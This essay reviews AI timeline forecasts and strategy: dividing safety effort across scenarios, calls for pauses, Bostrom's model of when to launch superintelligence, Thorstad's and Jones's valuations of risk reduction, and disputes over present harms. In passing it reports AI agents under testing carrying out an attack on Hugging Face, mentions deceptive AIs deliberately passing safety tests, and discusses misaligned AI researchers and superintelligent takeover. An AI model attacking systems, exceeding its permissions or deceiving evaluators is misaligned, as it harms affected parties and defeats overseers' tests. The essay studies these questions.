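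Whether a community should divide its effort between scenarios or concentrate on one depends on how quickly returns diminish. If every extra person achieved as much as the last, all 100 people in a community should work on the scenario with the highest probability times leverage. If returns instead follow Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the best plan divides people in proportion to probability times leverage. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and three times the leverage of late arrival. The early scenario then scores 0.6 and the late one 0.8, so about 43 people should prepare for early arrival, roughly twice as many as the probability alone suggests. By the same rule, the last column of tlevin's table would be a sensible way to divide a community's effort.

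Ord gives writing a book as an example of a long project. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should write it, because advanced AI might come too soon. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight, since his forecast implies only a 1 in 5 chance that a new book would come too late.

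By that measure alone, an author should drop the book only for a quick project worth more than 80% as much. Ord adds that safety work done now may have extra value because so few people are doing it. If the quick project did three times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one, it would need to be worth only 57% as much as the book before counting that extra value (0.8 ÷ 1.4). People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many long projects would still be the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

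Ord also describes how someone who takes late arrival seriously would behave. By 2035, export controls may have helped China build its own chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A planner should therefore be more open to ideas that couldn't work today and less willing to give up principles to please current business and government leaders. Safety advocates should also avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took another decade to arrive. Ord still sees no reason to relax, because he thinks everyone is in a race and doesn't know whether it is "a sprint or a marathon".

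### Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people in the field spend far too much time on these questions. In 2025 she argued that the danger had been clearly too high and too close for at least two years. In her view, anyone with a strong enough intervention can ignore most changes in the forecasts, and a plan that has to change with each new model is too fragile. She proposes indefinitely pausing development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She says this makes sense whether AI advances faster or more slowly than people expect.

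She had seen people abandon promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spend months finding a faster project that turned out to be worse. Like the student in tlevin's example, they treated the median forecast as a deadline and overlooked the good a project can do before it peaks.

Elmore is right that a date can't affect the choice between two plans if one is better at every date. But that condition is hard to meet, and a pause meets it only as a goal, because the way to get one depends on how much time is left. A campaign for an international treaty might need many years, while persuading a few companies might take months. Even someone who wants a pause as much as Elmore does would need to know roughly which dates are plausible before choosing between these two approaches.

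### What the November 2026 forecasts change

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), written three days after the AI Futures Project's update, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and should switch to seeking a pause or a sharp slowdown in that time. Jurkovic recommends persuading the companies directly and lobbying California's government, and thinks lobbying Congress or the president would become worthwhile only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

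The new forecasts from Lifland and colleagues and others change the probability of each date, but not how much good a given project would do if that date turned out to be right. Their effect on Forethought's comparison is easy to calculate. A project aimed at 2027 does more good than one aimed at 2035 if

chance of 2027 × cut in risk in 2027 > chance of 2035 × cut in risk in 2035 × (1.3 to 1.5)

Suppose a planner in January gave the 2027 scenario a 15% chance and the 2035 scenario 30%. Cutting the risk by 1 point in 2035 would then have been worth as much as cutting it by 2.6 to 3 points in 2027. If the planner now gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 only 15%, a cut of about 0.4 points in 2027 is enough. This change in the probabilities matters much more than whether the future is worth 30% or 50% more on the middle timeline. A reader who shares Tadepalli's doubts about the METR estimate would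 change the probabilities less.

Leverage has changed because time has passed. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought published its note and is now about 13 months away. Forethought found the most leverage for reducing takeover risk on timelines of 2 to 10 years, so the 2027 scenario now falls outside that range. Projects that need 18 months can no longer help in that scenario, however likely it has become. This is especially awkward for funders, because the scenario now deserves more of their attention but leaves them the least time to spend money well.

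Forecasts can also return to earlier dates. Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024) gave 2027 as the median date for AGI. In February 2026, Jurkovic changed this to the end of 2029 because progress in 2025 had been a little slower than predicted. An edit to the paper on 17 November moved the median back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Someone who had started a three-year project in February because of the later date would now expect to finish it more than a year too late.

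Elmore complains about this kind of replanning, though some projects are worth doing under either date. Jurkovic wants independent organisations to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and companies' use of computing power, because a pause would need such measurements within months. Clark also listed independent measurement among the actions that nobody would regret if powerful AI didn't arrive until 2040.

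## Whether to speed up safety work or slow AI down

People who can't predict when advanced AI will arrive can still try to change the date. If the safety work needs five years and AI is two years away, researchers can look for a way to finish in two years, or developers can slow down so that AI arrives in five. In November 2026, several of the forecasters with the shortest timelines argued for slowing AI down.

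### What the calls for more time ask for

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most capable models. Ideally, the whole industry would stop together, and governments would then reach an international agreement. The group believes that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. If developers train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

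Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also thinks "We need more time", and mentions that companies might agree among themselves to limit the pace or governments might impose a limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most demanding proposal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay.

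Christiano's pause would end when the work was good enough, and someone would have to judge when that point had been reached. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would last until governments decided to lift it.

### The case for launching despite the danger

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of advanced AI widely known. His 2026 paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about how long and how well they live. He rejects the common comparison of developing it to Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play are safe, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient will die without the operation, and 170,000 people already die every day.

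His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, it raises life expectancy when

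(1 − *p*) × 1400 > 40, which means *p* < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

If the new medicine gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. So even a modest medical advance could make up for a one in three chance of extinction, if life expectancy were all that mattered.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom assumes everyone would get the longer life, when the rich might keep it for themselves. If only 1% of people received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy would fall to 25%. Another reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only that launching raises life expectancy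 at risks up to 97%. He didn't mean it to show that such a risk is acceptable, and it leaves out fairness and much else.

### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also launch superintelligence later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone is *p*, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *k*. Waiting a little longer has three effects, given here per year of waiting:

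- Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by *k* × *p*.
- A share *m*₀ of people die before the launch. Each of them loses a chance of 1 − *p* of a very long life.
- People get an extra year of ordinary life, which is worth a fraction *m*₁ of a very long one (1/1400).

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *kp* + *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀(1 − *p*). Rearranged, this means that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

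(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

Under the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the best launch date is exactly when the risk falls to this threshold. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year (*k* ≈ 0.105), the threshold is about 18.6%. The best wait is then 8 months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%, and both figures match Bostrom's table.

The case for hurrying is weak when the risk of extinction starts at 20%. Waiting 8 months raises life expectancy by less than a year, from 1,120 years to just under 1,121. Waiting three years instead would lower it by only about 8 years and cut the risk to under 15%. When the risk starts at 50%, the best wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910.

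Many people care less about benefits that come later. With a discount rate of 3% a year, each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before it. Adding this rate to the bottom of the fraction lowers the threshold to 15.1%. A life of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life, so people have much less to gain from the gamble. Bostrom also considers cases where life after the launch is twice as good and where people value each extra year less than the one before. The table gives the best length of time to wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

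| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The model makes short delays look much more harmful than they are because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The actual figure is less than 0.8%, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of their risk of dying comes near the end of that time. At the actual death rate, the threshold in the basic model is about 6%. It rises slightly as the people now alive grow older, so with a starting risk of 20% they should wait roughly ten years instead of 8 months.

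Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year has a threshold of 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so for now she loses nothing by waiting, even if waiting reduces the risk only slightly.

### If safety work makes little progress

The best wait is short when safety work goes very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. In the basic model, it is best to launch immediately when safety work goes very slowly, since waiting would lead to deaths and barely reduce the risk. The next table assumes a starting risk of 50%.

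| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold in the basic model | Best wait in the basic model | Best wait with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | 142 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The discount rate reverses the advice in the first two rows. A wait of 142 years is practically never for anyone alive today, so people who discount the future at 3% should refuse a gamble that others should take at once. When the starting risk is 20% and safety work is very slow, the advice is to launch immediately at either rate.

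This advice also depends on counting only people alive now. In the model, 63% of them die during a 40-year delay. But other people will be born in that time, so for humanity as a whole the main downside of a delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how the timing of superintelligence affects the risk to humanity as a whole. It separates state risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which add up for as long as people are exposed to them, from step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the creation of superintelligence. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by about 1 percentage point.

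The paper takes its estimates of other dangers from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural disasters combined and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics, these risks add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

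Bostrom's basic model leads to the opposite conclusion when the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1 point a year. In the first year of delay, 2.5% of people would die, and each would lose a 50% chance of a very long life. That loss is equivalent to 1.25 points of risk, which is more than the 1 point that safety work removes plus the value of an extra year of ordinary life. The two results differ because Bostrom counts every death during the delay, while the 2022 paper counts only the loss of humanity's future.

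The 2022 paper's figures are rough, and its author calls those about AI very uncertain. The sum of 0.003 points also leaves out the danger from new technologies, such as engineered viruses, that might let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. The paper treats this danger as the best reason to hurry, because an aligned superintelligence could help people survive it. On the paper's figures, a delay would raise the total risk only if these technologies added more than about 1 point a year. A delay could also make AI itself more dangerous if war broke out, or if computer hardware kept improving and AI advanced suddenly once the delay ended.

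People who care mostly about their own lives might still accept a long delay. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

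### Faster safety work compared with a later launch

The same model shows how faster safety work compares with delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, falls by 10% a year, and developers will launch superintelligence in five years. The risk at launch will be 30%. If researchers double their pace, so that the risk falls by 20% a year, the risk at launch will be 16%. At the old pace, developers would have to wait another 5.6 years to reach 16%, and in the model 13% of people would die during that time.

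Faster safety work is therefore much better than delay when there is time for it to take effect. If the launch is only one year away, doubling the pace lowers the risk from 45% to 40%, and getting it below 20% would take a much longer wait. Delay also helps more when safety work is faster, because each year then removes 20% of the remaining risk instead of 10%.

### Whether to pause now or later

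Bostrom expects a pause to do the most good after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects safety progress to slow again after researchers have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the next year, before returning to 5%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The remaining risk falls by nearly half during that pause, compared with less than a quarter over the five years before AGI.

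If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, but the benefits would come five years sooner.

Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to stop before they build a superhuman AI researcher. They fear what a company might do with one internally, long before its public release. In Bostrom's model, a catastrophe can happen only at launch. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that assumption, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. If much of the danger comes before launch, a pause that starts when AGI exists may start too late. Bostrom's point about learning from real systems would then favour stopping at the most capable AI that people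 can reliably control.

A company might also be unable to pause for 1.3 years on its own. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so a longer pause would need their agreement or a government order. Someone who accepts his timetable therefore has a reason to start negotiating early, even if most of the technical work should come later.

Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is but developers can test it. In his model, each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. The best plan is then to launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3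 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, which is worthwhile in the model because people get the benefits sooner. The model includes dangerous systems that pass by luck, but not deceptive AIs that might pass deliberately.

### What Bostrom's critics dispute

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He leaves out the interests of people who don't exist yet and more exotic questions, such as whether AI systems might have moral status. In the discussion, he adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying separately.

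The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, including happy lives for their children, for the world not to end and, for some, to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had not done.

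Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and compared the paper's moral view to that of a sociopath. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that the paper often omits its own qualifications, such as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if future people don't count. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive today than on those who might live in the distant future. Habryka accepted this, but thought almost any politician would still call the end of humanity a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end.

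Other critics questioned the range of outcomes in Bostrom's model. Its worst outcome is death, but one reader feared that a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. People who consider that worse than death should accept less risk than the model allows.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a treatment that arrives within five years and slows age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would today. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, though it would greatly change his results. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he sees this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

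Some readers thought the paper was right to stress the harm caused by delay. One wrote that if a government held back AI that would have cured his cancer, the government would have harmed him, even if others called this only a "foregone benefit".

### How a pause could backfire

Even someone who wants a delay might oppose a particular pause. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Developers might move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and the system that enforces it could make governments more totalitarian.

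How likely these problems are depends on who imposes the pause:

| Type of pause | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company gives up some of its lead | Ends by itself when a competitor catches up | Too short if the lead is small |
| One government orders a halt | Can last longer | Work moves abroad or to the military |
| Countries agree on a ban | Can cover everyone if inspections work | Nobody ends it, or some countries cheat |

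One reader replied that many of these warnings describe failed pauses. A successful pause would also stop work on algorithms and secret projects, and would end when people around the world agreed to lift it. This fairly describes what campaigners want, but they can't be sure of getting it. If a good pause lowered the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and a bad one raised it by 5, a campaign would be worthwhile only if any pause it brought about had more than a one-in-three chance of being good.

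A failed campaign might still do some good, because governments could spend more on safety research as an easier alternative. Bostrom also thinks a limited agreement might avoid some of the dangers of a full ban. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Engineers could start developing the inspection equipment before either country agreed to stop.

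## Whether urgency needs the far future or neglects present harms

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today, but many philosophers also count everyone who might live later. Humanity could last for millions of years, so they think even a small reduction in existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) is worth far more than reducing poverty or improving health.

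Thorstad, who also wrote the critique of the singularity hypothesis, challenges this view in *High risk, low reward*. He grants for the sake of argument that the risk this century is very high, say 20%, then shows that a high risk doesn't strengthen the case for astronomical value and usually weakens it.

### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Thorstad starts with a model of Ord's in which every century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

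*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Now suppose that safety work removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk but doesn't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings this century's value plus the expected value of all later ones, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

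*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points of risk to a future worth 5*v*, and halving a 2% risk removes one point of risk to a future worth 50*v*. Both gain 0.5*v*, or half a century's worth of value. But if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, the work is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing one point gains 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

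More generous assumptions raise the gain, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of the risk.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is worth the same | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
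| Constant value, but the work cuts risk in every century | 0.56*v* | 56*v* |

Even 0.1*v* is a great deal. In the earlier invented example, starting a five-year project now instead of later lowers the risk from 14.5% to 12%, a relative reduction of 17%. If AI were the only threat this century, that reduction would be worth 17 years of life for all of humanity. So Thorstad's result doesn't justify neglecting work that noticeably lowers the risk.

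Thorstad disputes the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh everything else. With eight billion people alive, a trillionth of a century's value is about ten months of one person's life. He says lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more than removing a trillionth of the risk.

### If the danger ends soon

The value of reducing the risk becomes astronomical again if the risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level. Carl Sagan called this period of high risk the "time of perils". Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk stays at 20% per century until the period ends.

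| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

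Many urgency arguments imply an even shorter dangerous period. Their proponents expect superintelligence this century and hope that, if aligned, it will protect people from engineered viruses, wars and other AI systems. In Thorstad's model, the gain is then *fv* × *r*/*r*ₗ, where *r*ₗ is the risk per century afterwards. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 20*v* if the later risk is 0.1%. In this case, doubling today's risk doubles the value of the work, so people who expect the danger to end this century can be pessimistic about today's risk and still believe the work has astronomical value.

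Thorstad is unconvinced by three other reasons to expect lasting safety. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk as those countries' governments do. He thinks the argument needs a far larger change.

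In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the greatest risks come from new technology, not from consumption, and that countries spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to others. He also doubts that settling other planets would help much. It would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars.

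He mentions the argument from AI only in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. Supporting it would require showing that an aligned superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes without creating new ones, and that its protection would last. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would survive for about 1,000 centuries on average. Whoever controlled the AI would also have to keep using it well. Forethought's estimates count control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people as a bad outcome.

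No experiment today can settle these questions, but even a modest chance of lasting safety can make reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 2.1*v*, or 21 times as much as in the simple model. Nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance of lasting safety, and that 10% is a guess.

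### Counting only people alive today

Urgent safety work may be worthwhile without any of these assumptions about distant centuries. Thorstad himself allows that some of it may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the value of such work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million value that US agencies typically place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

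In his model, people divide their income between consumption and spending *x* on safety. A single risk of extinction comes at the end of a period of several years, and safety spending lowers it along a curve of diminishing returns:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, α measures how well the spending works, and *N* is the number of people. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it comes in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

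| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Risk comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| As many future people as live today also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The timeline matters less than one might expect. If advanced AI is five years away rather than ten, people should spend slightly more on safety each year but less in total, and more of the risk remains. Spending is still justified on a 20-year timeline, though at a lower yearly rate. Counting future people raises the optimal amount, but spending is justified even without counting them.

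Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of input values, again leaving out future generations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson, 2026). Jones told Gilson in an interview for Stanford's business school that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

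In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls below about 0.24%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a median of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, so at their estimate the best amount in the model is zero. This result is probably too strict for small research programmes, because the model's smooth curve leaves out the possibility that the first few million dollars could pay for unusually useful work.

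The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Forethought doubts that funders could usefully spend even tens of billions on new projects by the end of 2027. Jones's estimate is good evidence that a 1% risk deserves a large response, but not that spending $310 billion a year would produce one.

Counting only present lives doesn't always favour caution either. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people, like Bostrom's patients, might accept fairly large risks from AI if it also helped them live longer.

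### Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Other critics object that people are already suffering from AI while experts discuss extinction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, responds to *AI 2027* and to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He divides risks into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that focusing on the speculative risks diverts money and political attention and helps the largest companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep people safe.

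He draws on Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who by his account told the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI "is already killing us today". Her examples were lost jobs, surveillance, false information and the power of a few companies. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which she raises a different objection, that some arguments about extinction imply waiting until the most privileged people are in danger before treating a risk as serious. This is a good reason to help the people AI harms now, but a weaker reason to set extinction aside, since extinction would kill them too.

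At the end of November 2025, El Louadi wrote that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement by AI, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report on Anthropic has since made the second claim out of date. Even Tadepalli, who attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does, thinks AI contributed. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen an AI improve itself in a lasting cycle without people.

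His evidence of diminishing returns was also weak. He pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

Ranking risks by how well they are documented creates a further problem, because nobody can document an extinction in time to prevent it. El Louadi also rates superintelligence as nearly impossible to do anything about, but he rates the concentration of power low on the same scale and still wants governments to act on it immediately.

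### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five news items about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not tone.

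Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 |
| The same | 3 | +0.25 |
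| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 |
| The same | 3 | +0.12 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 |
| The same | 3 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 |
| The same | 3 | +0.07 |

The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more convinced that AI could do harm now. The only result that supports the objection is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

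The researchers don't seem to have favoured this answer. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes describing the existential risks as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

These experiments are good evidence of how readers react to a few headlines, but the objection also concerns governments, newspapers and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, describes that question as still open. Although a reader can worry more about both problems at once, a foundation that gives more to one usually has less for the other. Thorstad says concern for the far future has already moved donations from global health and poverty to existential risk.

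Evidence about governments is mixed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign that legislators had neglected present harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction from present harms is possible, for example if a lab must choose between removing bias from its data and studying how to control future systems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

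The critics have a better example in later events. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York were written for catastrophes and did not cover a real break-in, the attack on Hugging Face. But companies had lobbied against a stricter New York bill, so talk of catastrophe was not the only cause of the gap.

A mild version of the objection is easier to accept. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, say they take long-term risks seriously but complain that superintelligence gets too much attention when today's most capable models already need urgent regulation. Much of that regulation, such as outside testing and a duty to report incidents, would also help against later dangers.

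### Whether urgency serves the companies

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She added that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

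In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says warnings about superintelligence advertise AI companies' products as immensely powerful and draw attention away from how unreliable they are. Meanwhile, she says, the companies lobby to police themselves so that courts can't hold them liable under existing laws.

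Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this strategy would be sensible, since frightened voters may demand stricter rules. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. But Gebru's charge could still hold if companies warned about a distant danger while fighting rules that would constrain them now, and the lobbying in New York fits that description.

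A company's motives are a reason to distrust its word, but they don't show whether the danger is real. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, accepts that AI companies are flawed messengers and that people can reasonably accuse them of marketing and of trying to capture their regulators. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, still thinks people should take the warnings seriously. Several of the arguments are also older than the companies. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

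The charge that urgency is marketing has more force against the forecasts for 2027. METR is independent, but its evidence came from inside Anthropic, which kept much of it from readers. Anyone who suspects marketing therefore has good reason to want outside measurement of AI progress, as do many who believe the forecasts.

### If 2027 passes uneventfully

El Louadi treats the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion as evidence that one is unlikely soon. An uneventful 2027 would give critics a similar argument, whose strength would depend on what the forecasters had said.

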